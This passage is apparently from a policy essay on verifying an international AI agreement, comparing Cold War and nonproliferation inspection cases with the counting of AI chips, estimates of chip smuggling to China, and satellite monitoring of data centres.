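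Gorbachev agreed to let a joint American and British team visit some of Biopreparat's institutes. The two sides first negotiated which sites the team would see, how long it could stay, how many people could come and what they could record. Soviet officials used the delay to clean the buildings and prepare a cover story for each one, which they called a *legenda*. The team arrived in January 1991 and saw four institutes, which it had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

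At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts refused to open the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considered spurious. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the visitors saw chambers for testing how germs spread in the air after an explosion. Their hosts said the chambers were for agricultural projects and some milling machines were for grinding salt.

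The visitors learned a good deal, because Pasechnik had told them what to look for and they saw signs of explosions, which a medical institute would have little reason to set off. But they had trouble taking samples, could not work through documents and could not make anyone open a door. They left with stronger suspicions and no finding that Moscow had to accept.

On a return visit in December 1991, Soviet inspectors toured four American sites, where they saw derelict production equipment and crumbling storage bunkers from before 1969. They officially reported that the United States had a mothballed capability, but one of them, Kanatzhan Alibekov, later wrote that the tour had convinced him that the American programme was over. Alibekov was the first deputy director of Biopreparat. He moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and showed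 that the Soviet programme was larger than Pasechnik had described, though historians dispute some of his claims about earlier periods.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officials in charge, but he left them in their posts. After more defectors reported that the work was continuing, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in September 1992, which began the trilateral process.

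The new terms were far better on paper. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three countries agreed on 24 hours' notice, which left little time to prepare a *legenda*. They also agreed to limit sampling and recording to protect commercial secrets. In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute while American and British officials observed. Kelly recalled that the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

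Foreign teams visited more civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the talks stalled over access to military sites. Leitenberg says that Russia had committed to opening those too, and that its negotiators caused the talks to fail between 1993 and 1996.

Western funding was more effective than the right to inspect. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes and the agriculture ministry's plants to civilian work, and the foreigners who came with the money could see what was happening inside. Leitenberg considers this good assurance that those sites became legitimate, but the three main military laboratories never opened to outsiders. A bankrupt government had reasons to accept such an offer that a rich government with a secure police force would lack.

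### Fifty years on

The US State Department (2025) still accuses Russia of violating the convention. In its compliance report, it assessed that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and developed it further. The department pointed to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists had once turned viruses into weapons. It added that Russia had never listed its military sites in the annual declarations that parties exchange, and had made it a crime to disclose anything about the Soviet programme.

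This is a rival government's judgement, and the public version contains little of the evidence behind it. Renovating an old laboratory could serve a weapons programme or a legal defensive one. Leitenberg, who is no defender of Moscow, said in 2014 that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. The State Department admits it has similar trouble separating permitted health and defence research from prohibited work in Iran.

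The convention still has no inspectors, and both Russia and the United States are part of the reason. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol that negotiators had worked on for much of the 1990s. A few weeks later *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, reported that some people thought the United States had rejected the protocol because inspectors might have asked about such work. The Pentagon maintained that the projects were defensive and legal.

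A working group that the parties set up in 2022 has taken up the subject again. It meets in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and should report to a review conference in 2027. Meanwhile, governments make accusations against each other that nobody can test. In May 2026 Russia's representative in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* blames the lack of verification and compulsory reporting for turning the convention into an arena for political accusations. Many of Moscow's critics would probably agree.

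### How much of this applies to AI?

The Soviet case shows how little a treaty achieves when it relies on trust and on what intelligence agencies can find out for themselves. It does not prove that inspections fail against a closed state, because the convention provided for none and the 1991 visits took place by invitation. It is unclear whether proper inspections would have caught the programme. Kelly had more reason than most to want them, but he concluded that traditional arms-control methods were hard to apply to plants with both civilian and military uses.

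Some of the convention's weaknesses came from its drafting, and an AI agreement could avoid them. The convention did not cover research, so a state could legally do much of the early work. It also defined a violation by its purpose. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research, and its limit on unmonitored chips applies whatever their purpose.

The mobilisation plants are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet plants had up to a year to start production, but a data centre that serves a finished model to millions of customers can often switch to training a new one without construction, probably in days or less. If an agreement caps training but allows large numbers of chips for inference, each party will keep reserve capacity for training, and inspectors who visit once will see only what the chips were doing that day.

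An agreement that opened commercial data centres but exempted military ones would repeat a weakness of the trilateral process, in which foreign teams visited civilian institutes while the military laboratories stayed closed. Under a loose cap on compute, the exemption might be tolerable if outsiders knew the size of the closed data centres. Outsiders learn much less from the size of a closed military laboratory such as the one at Sergiyev Posad, because a small culture of a dangerous germ can be grown into a large one.

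The physical evidence differs as well.

| Hidden activity | What outsiders could notice | What sets it apart from legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Making a biological weapon | An ordinary factory or institute | Blast chambers, filling lines, open-air tests |
| Training a large model | Thousands of scarce chips, heavy power use, cooling equipment | Little that is visible from outside |
| Developing a better algorithm | Offices and a few servers | Possibly nothing except the researchers' notes |

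A fermenter is small, cheap and common, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of a small city. Such a cluster would be much harder to hide than a Biopreparat institute. Its purpose might be harder to prove than it was at Obolensk, because a forbidden training run needs no equivalent of a blast chamber.

A small research group is much closer to the fermenter. Two servers with a total of 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard, and a few dozen people could use them to test a more efficient way of training AI. Such a group might be even harder to find than the Soviet scientists, who had to grow plague, infect animals and set off explosions. In 1979 one accident exposed a whole district to anthrax. A mistake by the AI researchers would usually lead only to a failed experiment that nobody outside the group heard about.

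## What happened when closed states were watched or inspected?

Satellites, inspectors or both monitored nuclear and missile programmes in the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. These programmes provide a more direct test of monitoring than the work of Soviet biologists, who were never under a standing inspection system.

| Case | What the state hid | Access others had | How it came out | Time taken |
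|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles under SALT I | No large hidden force has come to light | Satellites and other remote sensors | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The purpose of a banned radar | Satellites, plus a tour in 1987 | Satellite photographs in 1983 | Six years from discovery to admission |
| Soviet SS-23 missiles | 72 missiles in allied countries | Inspections of declared Soviet sites | East Germany disclosed them in 1990 | About two years after the treaty was signed |
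| Iraq's nuclear programme | Secret plants, some beside declared ones | Routine inspections of declared sites | Defeat in war, then forced inspections | About a decade |
| North Korea's plutonium | Undeclared production | Inspectors who could take samples | Laboratory analysis in 1992 | Two months after the declaration |

### Silos, a radar and a missile factory

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, a cap on long-range missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against such missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that Moscow rejected inspections because it feared spying. Each side therefore had to rely on its own sensors, known as national technical means. The agreements banned interference with these sensors but did not list them. According to an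 American explanation in Krass's book for SIPRI, an incomplete list might have left the most sensitive sensors unprotected.

The lack of inspections also determined what the negotiators could limit. The journalist Robert Moss explained in *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?* (1979) that the United States could not count Soviet missiles, so the agreement counted launchers instead. Most of these were concrete silos, which were easy to see. Warheads mattered more, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, later noted that nobody could count them without on-site inspections. American officials accused Moscow of breaches, such as reusing old missile sites, but Baker finds that neither side is widely thought to have kept far more missiles than a ratified agreement allowed.

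The best-known Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty was a 30-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American satellites photographed it under construction in 1983, with its antenna pointing across Soviet territory. The treaty allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, so that they could not support a nationwide missile defence (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

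Soviet officials knew otherwise. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar's direction contradicted the treaty. The government let American visitors tour the site in 1987 and made a countercharge about a new American radar in Greenland. It stopped construction in October 1988. In September 1989, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the Americans that it was an early-warning radar, placed there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he publicly called it "a clear violation", and the Soviet Union began to dismantle it in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

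Satellites had found the radar before it could operate. An argument about its purpose then lasted six years, and better photographs did not settle it. Gorbachev conceded because he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons and the radar was blocking it.

By then the INF Treaty had given both sides the inspections that Moscow had refused in 1972. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors checked them, mostly by counting and measuring. A team of up to 30 Americans monitored the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which could still make larger missiles that the treaty permitted. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans wanted to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. The Moscow Times (2015) described how Jesse Helms, a senator who had opposed the treaty, used delays with the machine to argue that peace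 could not be verified. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let the machine scan their missiles, until the Americans changed their procedures.

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005), a critique by a physicist who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate. The Americans also found small breaches, such as two missiles that should have been removed from a Soviet base.

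INF Treaty inspections did not discover 72 SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty entered into force, and none of the three countries was a party. Washington first learned of the missiles in early 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. The Soviet Union had declared and eliminated 239 SS-23s, so the undeclared missiles made up nearly a quarter of the known total. American negotiators had never asked about missiles held by Soviet allies, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's missiles.

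### Iraq and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. Before 1991, its inspectors mainly verified the material governments had declared. According to Baker, the diplomats who designed this system assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret plants and that few countries could build a complete set of them. They also thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked.

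Iraq proved the assumption about intelligence agencies wrong. It ran part of its secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and came close to building a nuclear bomb. Other countries learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it dropped the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed for this.

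Inspectors used those exceptional powers to expose Iraq's programme, but they could not later convince the US government that it had ended, as the dispute over Saddam Hussein's palaces showed. For other countries, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location.

North Korea was the first big test after Iraq. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. It said it had extracted all of this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

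The amount of americium in a plutonium sample indicates when the sample was last purified, because one form of plutonium decays steadily into americium. The mixture of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. By July the inspectors' results no longer fitted North Korea's account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium matched neither the fuel it had supposedly come from nor the waste. According to a history published by the United Nations, the analyses pointed to several operations. They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

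IAEA inspectors needed to see where North Korea's nuclear waste had gone. In September 1992 they briefly visited two suspected sites. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey military building, but the IAEA later received information that it had a basement. North Korea refused a return visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party, which Baker identifies as the United States. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations.

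The laboratory work had exposed a false declaration in two months, but the board took another nine to reach a formal finding, and even then inspectors did not get into the basement. In May 1994 the agency warned that it had been unable to sample the reactor's fuel properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). GAO (1998), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that North Korea, which later built nuclear weapons, was still blocking safeguards on waste tanks that held critical evidence.

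### Why some violations came out

Satellites found the silos and the radar. The SS-23s and Iraq's programme came to light only after political upheaval or war, and the North Korean evidence came from samples that inspectors had collected on site. These cases suggest, but do not prove, that outsiders can find anything large and fixed but may need access or a human source to find anything small or with an innocent use.

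Detection depended on more than size. Iraq's plants were missed even though they were large and fixed, and some stood beside buildings that inspectors knew well. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to identify because it had an unusual shape and had to face a particular way. American intelligence eventually caught Russia developing a small, mobile missile that violated the INF Treaty, more than a decade after the treaty's inspections had ended, because the missile needed outdoor flight tests. The United States made its accusation about five years after development began, and five years after that Russia had still deployed fewer than a hundred of the missiles. Remote monitoring therefore seems to work best on things that look distinctive or have to do something conspicuous in the open, and a forbidden training run does neither.

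Inspectors seldom find secret sites without help. Baker counted four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and its ordinary procedures started none of those investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly because intelligence agencies tipped it off. In Iraq, it had powers granted after the Gulf War.

The cases also suggest that closed states accept intrusive verification when they want a deal, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev, or have lost a war, as Iraq had. North Korea fits only partly, since it wanted an agreement enough to admit inspectors but not enough to give them full access. A regime that agrees to inspections in principle may still refuse the most important visit.

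### Did closed states cheat while open ones complied?

Many American conservatives thought the arrangement was unfair. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that an open political system forced the United States to keep its promises, while secrecy let the Soviet Union break them. Under a ban on all nuclear tests, for example, the United States would stop testing, but Soviet scientists could continue if nobody detected them.

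Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance expert who later ran verification at the US arms control agency, collected evidence of how badly Americans kept secrets. In 1959 he pointed out that the Air Force had tried to keep its planned spy satellite secret, yet its contractor Lockheed had advertised in very large type for engineers to work on it. Soviet contractors did not have to advertise for engineers.

Katz also doubted that Washington would punish a violation it did find. In notes from about 1970 for the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, he called the threat to abandon a treaty almost empty. Governments, he argued, invest too much in getting one. When the Soviet Union openly ended a pause in nuclear testing in 1961, Americans still agonised over whether to resume their own tests. Others distrusted the evidence. Commentary's *Disinformation* (1982) described a deep dispute inside American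 intelligence about whether the Soviet Union was feeding it false information.

Hafemeister replies that Soviet violations of the nuclear treaties did little harm. The US government listed six violations of the INF Treaty, which he attributes mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union gave up missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up missiles that could carry 856. He considers the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation but militarily insignificant, because it would not have helped much to shoot down American missiles.

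Some American accusations were wrong. In 1987, six US agencies split three to three on whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded an agreed limit, and Ronald Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. The dispute was about how well the rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves, which affects how large an explosion looks from far away. Americans took measurements at the site in 1988, and the government withdrew the charge in 1990. A closed state that is complying can therefore also benefit from letting inspectors in.

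Hafemeister had worked for the Senate's Democratic majority, which favoured these treaties. His assessment covers only nuclear agreements, so it leaves out Biopreparat, the sceptics' best evidence. The record supports a narrower claim than either side made, which is that the Soviet Union largely kept the limits others could check but secretly broke the biological weapons ban, which they could not check. American compliance was also less automatic than the sceptics implied, because US negotiators kept quiet about West German missiles when it suited them.

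### The violations that nobody found

The best-known objection to all such records also comes from Katz. In April 1979 Moss summarized Katz's basic argument as "we have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden", and referred readers to Katz's 45-page monograph, *Verification and SALT* (1979), which the Heritage Foundation had just published. Katz had used the same reasoning about a decade earlier in the NRO notes, where he complained that American analysts had grown overconfident because they judged their skill by what they had found.

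Nobody can calculate monitoring's detection rate without knowing how many violations remain hidden. If monitoring caught eight of ten known violations, the rate appears to be 80%. But the real rate is 40% if another ten violations are still secret, and 8% if another ninety are.

Historians learn of a missed violation only after a defector, a lost war or a change of government exposes it, so they know more about the failures to catch Iraq and the Soviet Union than about failures to catch governments that stayed in power.

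Baker reports that the strongest monitoring system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. But each system has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, which adds to the uncertainty. If there were three violations, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

There is some reason to think that few nuclear secrets remain. Baker argues that states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, both of which require others to know about them. Most nuclear states announced their success, though Israel and South Africa kept quiet for a time. Katz similarly argued that Moscow needed Washington to have a rough idea of its missile strength, so it did not entirely want to hide what American analysts had been looking for. He warned that this could change, and suggested that the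 Soviet Union could hide 500 missiles inside ordinary light factories by digging the holes at night and vacuuming up the dirt.

A state that secretly broke an AI agreement would have less reason to reveal it than a state that secretly built nuclear weapons. A secret model could help its owner break into foreign networks or speed up weapons research without anyone else knowing it existed. In this respect a covert AI project is more like a biological weapons programme than a nuclear arsenal, so the fairly reassuring nuclear record probably overstates how often outsiders would learn about one.

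Katz proposed a way to measure detection directly, which he called Hiders and Finders. One American team would secretly build weapons sites within a 250,000-square-mile area of the United States, and another would look for them from the air. The organisers would know how many sites existed, so they could calculate the share that the searchers found. Katz presented the idea to about a hundred audiences over a dozen years, and at least 95% of people said they would rather hide than find. By about 1970 nobody had run the exercise.

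Governments could try the same thing with AI chips hidden in their own countries, but the results would depend on who hid the chips. Katz thought the upright officials who usually imagined how the Soviets might cheat were bad at it.

### What carries over to AI

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, finds several nuclear precedents that would help with verifying agreements on AI chips. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so there is precedent for disclosing the location of a data centre. Under New START, a later US-Russian treaty, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that kept the design secret.

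Nuclear inspectors' use of random sampling would transfer particularly well to AI chips. In Baker's sketch, every chip has a unique identifier, and inspectors ask to see chips picked at random from a site's declared list. If a state has removed 1% of the chips from a very large site, checking about 230 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the site, but the method cannot detect chips that were never on the list.

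The chemical analysis that caught North Korea would not work on AI. Plants that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was being used for. One advantage in verifying AI is that advanced chips come from a much more concentrated supply chain than uranium does.

An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake that Iraq exploited, by sending inspectors only to declared data centres and leaving everything else to intelligence agencies. The IAEA gained broader access afterwards, but it still finds it hard to rule out secret sites. For 2021, its evaluations on that question were still unfinished for 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the stronger rules, most of which nobody suspected of wanting a bomb.

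Baker outlines, but does not recommend, a scheme for detecting undeclared chips. It would track chips from manufacture onward, using monitors at factory gates, checks on purchases of chip-making equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings. A state that makes its own chips would have to let those monitors into its factories, and a state that had stockpiled chips before the agreement would have to declare them honestly.

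## Could a closed state hide its chips and data centres?

Outsiders can look for undeclared compute by counting chips at the factory and following them to a data centre, or by looking for the data centre itself, which needs land, power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this search as a separate task from checking what declared machines do.

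### Counting chips from the factory onward

Counting works by subtraction:

undeclared chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips declared

Manufacturers and customs offices supply most of these figures, and the state supplies the last one. The result is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of them can be as big as a covert project.

The records are better for AI chips than for most goods because few companies can supply the key parts and equipment, and each knows what it sold and to whom. A leading chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply them with data. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory produced outside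 China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Analysts can check one stage of the supply chain against another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers consume (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). It derives these figures from its estimates of chip sales, then compares them with analyst and industry reports of supply (*AI chip components documentation*). If a designer had bought enough memory for a million chips but reported selling 800,000, monitors would know to ask about the other 200,000. Customs records give a rough idea of where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

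The number of chips to count is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as many as the world owned at the end of 2025. A 1% error in counting that year's production would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that reported their own location would make the count easier to keep up to date, but most existing chips would still have to be traced through paperwork.

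Foreign suppliers' records are much less useful if a state makes its own chips, and China already makes some of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and the Chinese company SMIC now manufactures most of them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. It based this estimate on where the memory would come from. About 750,000 chips would use a cheaper type of memory. The rest would use high-bandwidth memory: 430,000 from supplies Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 from Chinese production, and 80,000 from new smuggling. Foreign parts made the estimate easier. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C,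 Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Epoch expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. As Chinese parts replace imported ones, outside analysts will have fewer sales records to work from. Their estimates currently agree quite well. For 2025, Epoch put Huawei's output at 800,000 chips, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at 805,000. But neither organisation can check its figure against Huawei's books, and both estimates may contain the same mistakes.

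If the 2026 estimate were a tenth too low, analysts would miss 88,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds given earlier, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about eight hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months.

A state that makes its chips at home may also get fewer of them. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch thinks that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. So at least for this decade, China's own chips are harder to count, but there are fewer of them. A future regime might have much better factories. Monitors at the factory gates would solve most of the counting problem if the regime admitted them. If it refused, others would be suspicious but still wouldn't know how many chips had left the factory.

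### Smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the rules throughout, so investigators have had several years of practice at finding hidden chips.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated how many chips got through. Its researchers used indictments and press reports to list every publicly alleged case from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had left legitimate channels. These cases added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

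Epoch's second estimate multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

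The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. On its own, a count of 300,000 traced chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators found 80% of them and 3 million if they found 10%. Katz also objected to American estimates of Soviet cheating because nobody knew what share had been detected.

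Epoch's range may also be too narrow. Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates, which shrinks the spread, but some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both. Other estimates look similar but add little independent support. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch borrowed much of its black-market model from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for its own estimate.

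Suppose China had been party to an agreement at the end of 2025 and had declared 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million by legal import or domestic production. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Outsiders could not have known whether the declaration was complete or a million short. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

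Even the figure of 300,000 "traced" chips is uncertain. About nine-tenths of them come from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips Megaspeed had bought. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all its chips were accounted for, the traced total would fall by about 40%.

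Nvidia had made these chips, knew who had bought them and was looking for them in countries willing to let it in, but people were still arguing about 50,000 of them a year later.

Customs data may also reveal chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

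The comparison was possible because the Chinese figures included the servers. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so importers probably had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But a government secretly breaking a treaty could leave such imports out of its statistics.

Individual shipments are much harder to find in public records. *Covert Compute*, by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, and says its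 totals almost certainly understate the trade. The 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian statistics.

Customs officers also catch only a little at a time. Malaysia seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 (OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). In October it stopped another shipment worth $12.2 million, which the sender had declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Later investigations can uncover much more, because one arrest may expose years of earlier deals. In November prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). But an arrest a year after the chips arrived might be too late for an AI agreement.

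All these chips evaded export controls, not a treaty with inspections. American officials had no right to enter Chinese data centres, and China had not promised to declare what was in them. A treaty could provide both, which would make missing chips easier to find. But journalists learned a great deal about the smuggling because the black market was open. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in China and spoke to 25 of them. If a closed state ran the smuggling itself, it would not need to advertise, and reporters would have no distributors to interview.

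A count by country also misses chips that a state uses in other countries. Renting Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies is generally legal, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. In November 2026 researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres as one possible explanation. Such traces may reveal what kind of chip a developer used, but not which country it was in, and outsiders can look for them only in models they can get hold of. Rented chips are probably a smaller problem for a treaty than smuggled ones if the host country joins the treaty and lets inspectors in.

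### What satellites show

In the Supermicro case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers or more. According to Grunewald, those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Chips have to run somewhere, so investigators can follow up an implausible order by searching for the building that houses the chips, or start from an unexplained building and search for the orders that supplied it.

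Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Analysts can therefore use the number, type and size of the cooling units outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

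The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had so few cooling towers that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 megawatts of computers. Some photographs also showed signs that the cooling equipment was running. They appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" around several fans suggested that the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

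Converting the building's megawatts into a number of chips required information that photographs could not provide. The estimate therefore used Epoch's figures for Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. It came to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). Because the estimate relies on the count of chips sold, it cannot serve as an independent check on that count.

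Satellites are better at giving early warning. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At another large site in Inner Mongolia, near Ulanqab, this took about 15 months. A government that noticed a new site of this size at the start would have more than a year to ask about it before anyone could train a model there.

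But the analysts used public information as well as photographs. Work at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and in September 2026 the local government announced that one building had passed a completion check. Huawei's documents described servers for training large models. The company that built the Ulanqab site had held a signing ceremony with the city government and said that the campus handled training. A closed state could stop publishing such information. Its data centres would still be visible from space, but analysts would find it harder to tell which of many large buildings they were.

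*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report by an experienced imagery analyst, gives two examples of photographs correcting a company's account. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only around August. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

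The analyst cautions that ordinary satellite photographs show only the outside of a building, so they cannot reveal how many chips are inside or what those chips are doing. They are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes from month to month. Power estimates are also rough. Epoch's method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for the Memphis site, whose published capacity was 300. Some designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, and clouds can block the view.

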